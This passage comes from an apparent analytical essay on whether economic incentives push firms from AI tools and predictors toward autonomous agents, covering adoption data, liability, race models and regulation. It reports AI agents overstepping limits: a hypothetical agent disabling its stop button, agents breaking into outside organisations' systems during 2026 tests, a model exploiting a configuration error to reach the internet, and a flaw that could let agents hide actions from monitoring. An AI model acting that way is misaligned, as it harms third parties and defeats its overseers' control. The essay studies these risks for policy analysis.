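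The calculation is the maximiser's formula from the discussion of goal-directedness, with a utility of 1 if the goal is reached and 0 otherwise. The combination can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goal of its own. In the laptop example, disabling the stop button made on-time delivery slightly more likely. An honest predictor would output the higher probability, and a program that chose actions only by their probability of on-time delivery would disable the button. If the predictor were capable and strategically aware enough, the combination would be an APS system.

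An agent that chooses actions by using a predictor might not compete well with one trained to act. If it considered 20 actions at each of 50 steps, it would need 1,000 predictions, and something would have to suggest the actions. A trained agent could choose its 50 actions directly. Its developers could also reward it during training for using tools successfully, which LawZero's rules forbid for the predictor.

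This creates a problem for the predictor whether or not the combination works well. If it does, the market for predictors also supplies agents. If it is too slow or expensive, buyers who need action will choose ordinary agents. A firm whose system falls between these cases would be tempted to make it faster by training the predictor on the results of its actions. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training brings back the pressure towards hidden goals that their design is meant to remove. Barak's comparison with a forklift helps explain why the temptation would be strong, since the firm would already have most of the expensive intelligence.

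### When the best advice is to use an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself propose being turned into an agent. Someone might ask it for the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources and may be more capable than anything else its owner has, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without making it explicit, for example by having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

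One commenter replied that a tool told to do something and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would carry on. Armstrong answered that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still contain an agent. The commenter also said that Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps can only suggest routes, whereas the options for a predictor that assesses any plan written in ordinary language could include turning itself into an agent.

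Armstrong's argument holds even if the tool is honest, although he thinks some tools might deceive people. If the agent cost less than a tool with a clerk, and the manager in the refund example asked for the cheapest way to handle requests, an honest tool would recommend the agent. LawZero's design tries to ensure that a predictor has no stake in which option people choose, but that can't make the agent more expensive.

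Another commenter asked how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent when each step seems like a good idea. This may be the most realistic version of the argument. A firm might let the system send routine emails, then approve small payments, then choose suppliers, without ever deciding to buy an agent.

### Auditable code and the user's choice

Bengio and colleagues respond to the concern that agents will outcompete predictors by proposing a system with separate parts for acting and predicting. Readable code would search databases, run software or take other actions, while the predictor would estimate the results of those actions and serve as a guardrail. The predictor could use tools to improve an answer, but its training would not reward it for the effects of using them. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

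This design is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals because an inspector can read the code and find the agent's goal, its spending limit and the harms it must avoid. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a trained agent. If the design works, an agent built this way might be much safer than an ordinary one, and it would be less likely that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, which is Carlsmith's third premise.

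However, an agent's behaviour can be hard to foresee even when its code is readable. The program that orders laptops may contain one line telling it to choose the action most likely to bring them on time. An inspector reading that line would not see a plan to disable the stop button, because the plan would come from the predictor's knowledge of the world. The guardrail could catch the plan only if its list of harms included interfering with the button.

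The answer also depends on users keeping the guardrail. A user who controls the whole system could delete the guardrail, raise the level of risk it accepts or give it a very narrow list of harms. LawZero could refuse to run systems altered in these ways on its own computers, but it could not stop people from running altered copies elsewhere once it had given them away. When it announced the 2026 paper, LawZero (2026) said the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

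A firm may have a financial reason to remove the guardrail even if it means no harm. Suppose the guardrail blocks 5 of every 100 actions, and each blocked action costs the firm $40 of staff time, an average of $2 per action. If the guardrail prevents an average of $1 per action in losses to the firm and $10 in losses to other people, switching it off saves the firm $1 per action but costs society a net $9. The firm will keep the guardrail only if it has to pay for the harm to others or the law requires the guardrail.

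## What developers have built and firms have bought

The leading AI companies were already selling agents to the public before Bengio founded LawZero. If the economic claim is right about ordinary products, buyers should have moved from tools to agents once agents worked well enough, and should have had little reason to move back.

### From chat windows to delegated work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For about two years after that, most AI products were tools in Karnofsky's sense, though people were already trying to build agents. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, repeatedly prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal and then carried it out. It attracted a lot of attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps.

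Agents from the leading companies followed in late 2024 and early 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its Claude model operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. In February, OpenAI added deep research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, the same month.

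*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Developers released 24 of them, or gave them major agentic features, during 2024 and 2025. The index covers products chosen for being highly agentic, so it can't show what share of all AI products were agents.

By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising delegation directly. On the launch page for its latest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it promises that customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It also reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test itself, so the result is a poor guide to how Astra behaves elsewhere. But putting the figure in its sales material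 shows that OpenAI expects customers to care about overreach, which fits Grace's view that buyers dislike it.

### The length of task an agent can finish

Tools came before agents. METR's measurements suggest that early agents failed because the models couldn't do enough work without help, so the delay probably wasn't due to a lack of demand.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each model a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of roughly this form:

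P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is 5 hours and *b* is 1, the model would finish 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks.

Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, which goes a long way towards explaining AutoGPT's failures. METR (2026) published these figures for later models:

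| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its later figures for these models differ somewhat. On the original figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

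Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress just after GPT-4 look less impressive. The horizons in the table are all above 30 minutes, where human time is a better guide to difficulty.

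In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, though the range of uncertainty is wide, running from 8.5 hours up to 55 (a 95% interval). METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. With only five tasks, the result on one can decide whether that rate is above or below 50% at that length. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

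A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite measures of success. The people METR timed were new to each task, and somebody who already knew the project might have finished much sooner.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This weakness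 matters more to the strong claim than the length of the longest coding task, because choosing a company's strategy is more like designing a test than repairing a program.

### What agents are sold to do

Developers advertise 12 of the 30 agents in the index for research and summarising information, 11 for business processes such as sales, personnel and IT support, and 7 for operating websites and other software. In research, the most common use, the agent chooses its own searches, but a person reads the report and decides what to do.

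Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes.

| Kind of agent | Level | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1–3 | The next instruction after each set of actions |
| Business agent during setup | 1–2 | What starts it, what it may do and its limits |
| Business agent in operation | 3–5 | Sometimes nothing until the task ends |
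| Browser agent | 4–5 | In some products, logins and payments |

Some of the business agents start without a user's request when an email arrives or a database changes. Whether an agent asks for approval mostly depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Several programming agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, asks before it makes a payment. Perplexity's Comet browser doesn't ask for approval once the user has made a request. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them, which is surprising because a stop button should be easy to add.

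These ratings also show that customers often choose between a tool and an agent with each request, rather than when they buy. A single chat product can answer a question at level 1 and carry out deep research at levels 3 to 5.

Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers have mostly adapted a few general models instead of training a separate system for each job. Business agents are usually allowed a narrower range of actions than the others, and from the outside they look quite like Drexler's bounded services, even though they run on general models.

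### Where the money went

The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before its IPO, contains the best public figures on what customers pay. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, the year Claude Code came out. That timing fits the economic claim, though Anthropic's models also improved in other ways that year.

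CNA divides Anthropic's revenue by how customers pay. Most comes from businesses that pay for each token the model processes, and the rest includes monthly subscriptions. This doesn't separate agents from chat, because a company pays by the token whether Claude answers its lawyers' questions or rewrites its software unaided, and a subscription can cover both. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Agents probably account for a large part of that, since an agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a person asking a few questions, but any percentage would be a guess. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it has not published a similar prospectus.

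According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), for every $100 a group of Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, even counting those who left or cut back. Firms wouldn't do this if they found the products useless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

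Much of this money goes to Anthropic's suppliers. Computing and infrastructure costs were equal to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

### Adoption without a visible effect on earnings

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, conducted in May and June 2026. Of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

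Chatbots were still more widespread than agents. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents and a similar share for coding agents. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but even there only 10–12% of respondents reported scaling them. The survey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps by itself, so a company could count one that stops for approval at every important step.

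The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI was 37%, compared with 39% in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The share hardly changed while large companies were adopting agents, but this is only weak evidence that agents don't raise earnings. The 37% covers companies of every size and all uses of AI, and it wouldn't change if a company's gain grew from 1% of earnings to 4%. However, the share who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant was also flat, at about 6%.

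Workers were more positive, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. A worker who finishes early doesn't raise the company's earnings unless the company sells more or spends less on staff, and few companies seem to have cut staff so far. The share of respondents who expected in 2025 that AI would reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later.

One survey result suggests that coding agents are changing what firms buy. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents, but about 20% said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

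### The help that agents still need

OpenAI has unusually detailed figures on how often agents finish real work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So people still had to help with more than half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. A firm that removed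 its reviewers because of a 46% success rate would need another way to find those mistakes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, whereas METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. Some of this gap may exist because the time estimates were based on different people, and those METR timed were new to the work. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real projects, which Naam emphasises. He thinks the gap is widening, but the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

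OpenAI's researchers value agents despite these failures. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Over 20 working days that comes to $48,000 a month, about 56 times what the software company in He and colleagues' study was spending per developer on its main coding tool that April. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, so the real difference is smaller. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing and 40% of its staff.

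The best evidence for large gains comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

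These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. An agent that fails on half its tasks can still save a lot of time if somebody notices the failures quickly. AI companies are also better placed to benefit than an insurer or a car manufacturer, since they can more easily rearrange their work around agents and have staff who understand them.

### Institutions that change slowly

The economist Kevin Bryan expects that difficulty to delay most of the benefit. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a comment on Hadfield and Koh's work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he argues that the gains from agents will lag behind their abilities, "perhaps by many years". A worker can start using a chatbot alone, but to get the most from an agent, a company has to change what he calls its architecture, including its management skills, communication habits, contracts and legal obligations.

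He lists five requirements for using an agent, in order of difficulty. Its owner must be able to explain the task, and the agent must try to do it. Better models help mostly with these two. The agent must also succeed when other people and agents respond to what it does, and it must get the information and help it needs from them. Finally, business partners, customers and regulators must allow it to act.

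A car manufacturer might want an agent to choose a supplier. Workers who would have to work harder with a new part may hide how useful it is, and managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. If the agent negotiates a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, somebody still has to sign it and may be liable for terms that no person could read.

Bryan compares this with farming after 1885. A farmer could soon see the use of an electric light or a faster trip to market, but tractors and electric water pumps eventually mattered much more. Farmers needed new ploughs, local dealers, mechanics and larger farms to get the full benefit of tractors, and thirty years later many were still waiting for it. Bryan is arguing by analogy and doesn't estimate the delay for agents. But some of the changes he recommends have come quickly. He wrote in October 2025 that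 firms would have to rethink how they evaluate software if agents could write it cheaply for a single project, and within a year 32% of McKinsey's respondents reported building software that their firms would otherwise have bought.

One reply is that a sufficiently capable agent, unlike a tractor, could install itself. It could connect a company's databases, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and find out which departments were withholding information. If so, people would no longer set the pace of adoption, and a delay of decades might shrink to a few years or less. New companies could also organise themselves around agents from the start and take customers from older ones.

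This reply is convincing for the technical work, which agents already do in part, but less so for Bryan's last requirement. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet because the browser didn't identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. A more capable browser could have written a better legal argument or evaded detection better, but it couldn't have authorized its own access to the site.

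The reply also depends on something close to the system in the strong claim. To reorganise a company, an agent would have to understand who has power there, who would lose from each change and how to win them over. If slow integration is holding profits back, firms have a reason to want agents that understand these things. But this doesn't establish that such agents will arrive before the alternatives can compete, and a long delay would give developers of predictors and better tools more time.

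### How far the sales record reaches

The evidence for the weak claim is clearest in software. Agents had to compete with existing tools that suggested code for programmers to accept or reject, and companies still bought agents on a large scale. In most other work, people still use chatbots more often than agents. Agents may need more time there, since most of them appeared only recently.

Sales to ordinary firms are much weaker evidence about the strong claim, because a company that buys an agent to answer support requests may still refuse to let one plan its strategy.

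The demand most relevant to the strong claim comes from the developers themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and OpenAI denies that its own reporting signals that it intends to automate the whole process. Both companies have also held back some work over safety. Anthropic, for example, delayed training a powerful new model. But AI research is one of the kinds of work Carlsmith associates with real power, and a few weeks' delay can matter when a competitor is improving quickly. The usual reasons for keeping people in charge of strategic decisions are therefore weaker in AI companies than on an ordinary company's board.

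## What can weaken or override the incentive

A profitable agent may still go unsold if its developer has to pay for the damage it does or if customers stop trusting it. A law or an agreement between rivals could also restrict its sale. In 2026, several leading developers found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The developers' responses are the best evidence so far of how strong these restraints are.

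### Making the firm pay for harm to others

Liability law can make a firm pay for the harm its agents do to other people. In the earlier guardrail example, this liability would be enough to make the firm keep the guardrail.

Liability can also determine whether the firm uses an agent at all. Suppose an agent is worth $35 more per task to a firm than a tool with a reviewer, before counting errors, but gets 2 more tasks in a hundred wrong. Each extra error costs the firm $500 and a stranger $3,000. If the stranger can't recover anything, the extra errors cost the firm $10 per task, and the agent is still well worth using. If the firm has to pay both amounts, the errors cost it $70 per task, and it does better with the tool.

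Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has, and no one could sue after human extinction. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million, or 1% of that. RAND estimated that the safety benefit would have to be worth more than a year of GDP to justify choosing tools, and no court could collect that much from one company.

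Insurance can make AI companies pay some of the cost of an accident before it happens, because insurers charge for the risk in advance and can require precautions in return for cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition already gives AI companies a reason to prevent many kinds of accident, since safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that they neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurers are likely to struggle with these catastrophes too, because they have no past claims from which to set a price and their own assets are limited.

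*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a partial answer to the problem of limited assets. It argues that smaller disasters and existential ones would come from the same failure of alignment, and that a developer can't tell beforehand which kind would occur. A developer that holds back for fear of lawsuits over smaller disasters would therefore also reduce the risk of an existential one. This seems plausible, but it depends on the smaller disasters being likely and expensive enough to deter a company that expects enormous gains from going first.

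### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

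Bengio blames these incidents on the way developers train agents. Whatever the cause, the incidents could have driven customers away from the developers, since a firm has good reason to worry about giving its passwords to an agent that has broken into someone else's system.

There is little sign that the incidents reduced demand. Anthropic's customers were spending far more in September than a year earlier, although Anthropic had disclosed its breaches in July. Spending might have grown faster without the incidents, so this doesn't prove that buyers didn't care. But the incidents happened during the developers' own training and testing, and the victims were outsiders, so a customer whose own agent had worked well had no direct loss. A customer who did lose trust in OpenAI could also switch to another company's agents, in which case OpenAI would lose business but demand for autonomy wouldn't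 fall.

### What developers paused and resumed

Developers reacted more strongly than their customers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reports that after the Hugging Face incident it first paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

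OpenAI later noted that these pauses had not halted all research. In August, many research workloads involving its Astra models had yet to move to more secure systems, but OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The second pause, after the September incident, was broader and covered training of OpenAI's most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before resuming, OpenAI barred the training systems from the internet and fixed flaws that its own agents found when assigned to attack its defences.

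Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

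The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Nothing in these announcements suggests that either company replaced agents with tools or predictors. OpenAI's changes limit what an agent can reach and make it easier for staff to notice and stop bad behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so its response to unsafe agents partly depends on using more agents.

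This approach has modest running costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the monitored models do. If the same applied to an agent that needed $5 of computing per task, monitoring would add $1, far less than the $40 of review that the agent saved in the earlier example. Developers therefore have a strong reason to try to make agents safe enough to sell before they consider a different design. They can accept a few weeks' delay if they know which fault they are fixing, but the incidents are weak evidence that they would stop for a year because of a risk they couldn't yet identify.

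### Competition between firms that share the danger

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for a slower pace to give safety research and institutions time to catch up with AI's capabilities. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the outside evaluators. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

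A company might call for everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm's progress, so it becomes less likely to win while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms to the race shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe.

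Above a certain number of competitors, firms race to build AGI even though each expects that achieving it would do the firm more harm than good. This can be rational. Suppose the first of three firms to build AGI will earn $100 billion if all goes well, but there is a 50% chance that AGI causes a catastrophe that costs every firm $150 billion. The winner would lose $25 billion on average, so all three firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a firm expects the other two to continue, it will lose $75 billion on average by staying out. Joining gives it a one-in-three chance of being first, which cuts its expected loss to about $58 billion. Joining would be the better choice even if it raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 59%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide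 region".

In the Chicago model, if one company credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) summary of the paper. The commitment has to be credible because a rival that expects the pause to end next week has no reason to change its plans. OpenAI's pauses would not meet this condition, since OpenAI decided for itself when to resume and did so within weeks.

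Even a convincing commitment doesn't always make rivals slow down. In a related model, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that a small amount of restraint by one of *N* equal labs makes the others slow down only if

Π / *B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

where Π is the prize for commercial leadership and *B* is what each lab keeps if it survives, whether or not it wins. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times *B*, and with four, more than eight times.

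When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win, so they would lose more in a catastrophe and have more reason to be cautious. But with three or more labs, each remaining rival's chance of winning also moves closer to a half, where an extra month's lead changes it most, which gives those rivals a reason to speed up. A large prize strengthens the reason for caution.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

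Gan also calculates how much a lab has to gain in safety before it will accept a delay. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A lab in the race accepts another month's delay only if that lowers *H* by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The monthly discount rate, *r*, is 0.25%, and κ, which measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, is 7.5%. The prize makes up half of everything the labs stand to gain, so π is 0.5. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the danger by about 8.3%. The first term includes *N*, the number of labs, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because slowing down equally would not change anyone's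 chance of winning.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three race but spend five times as much on safety | 75% | 54% |
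| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. But the common rule nearly stops research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If nobody would accept a delay of more than 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race, so it describes the incentive to be first better than the incentive to sell agents.

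Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful that firms will slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm that keeps going puts its own future profits at risk.

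Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from the Chicago model mainly in letting firms watch and respond to each other, rather than decide only once. Mutual restraint therefore depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies could help with this as well as with safety, because evaluators who reported on a company's unreleased models could reassure its rivals that it wasn't secretly racing ahead.

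### Audits without a limit on speed

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee responsibility for oversight. The accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor or testing method.

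If the companies follow it, the accord could make incidents like those of July less likely. But in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from being early. Better safety work can encourage labs to go faster. In the table, spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by about 21 points, even though the labs respond by raising the share of their computing that goes to capability research from half to three-quarters.

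Compulsory audits would stop companies from abandoning them when they became inconvenient, but each company would still choose its own speed. State laws had little time to affect the events of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect only in January 2027. At the federal level, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is therefore due at the start of February 2027.

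An agreement on speed would also raise a problem under competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products. An agreement on audits would mostly avoid this problem. Gan suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that his model shows an exemption would be harmless. Without a clear exemption, lawyers might advise a company that wants a joint slowdown not to discuss it with its rivals.

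### Aguirre's limits on autonomous general AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes rules that would favour tools over the most dangerous agents. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases their leaders could face criminal charges.

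A system that lacked one of the three properties would get a *safe harbour*, meaning its developer would usually be liable only when at fault. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow, and a personal assistant could qualify because its abilities are limited. A very capable general system could qualify if it was passive and largely unable to act by itself. A company choosing between a general agent and an equally intelligent tool would have to weigh the agent's higher earnings against its much larger legal risk.

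Aguirre starts with liability because regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He also wants governments to cap the computing used to train a model and the rate at which a system can run. Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so governments could enforce these caps through those companies. For example, chips could stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence.

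The main objection to a cap is that it has to hold everywhere and for a long time. Aguirre accepts that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving, and that at least the United States and China would have to decide against building superintelligence and then agree on how to verify each other's restraint. He also accepts that better algorithms could make a cap obsolete. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a developer could match today's performance in five years with about a hundredth of the computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would then cover more and more ordinary computers.

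In the Chicago model, when few firms compete, giving each more resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety. A milder limit on resources, one that slows the race without ending it, could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

The safe harbour for passive systems may be even harder to enforce, because a short program is enough for users to turn a predictor into an agent. A developer could sell a very capable model as a tool, and its customers could make it autonomous. Regulators would then have to hold customers responsible too, possibly millions of them.

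## How the date of full automation changes the case

Governments need years to set up liability rules, treaties and caps on computing, and researchers need years to develop a different kind of AI. How much time they have depends on when machines can do all the work people do now. Forecasts of that date range from the next few years to the end of the century, both because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and because they are often forecasting different events.

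### Tasks, occupations and actual use

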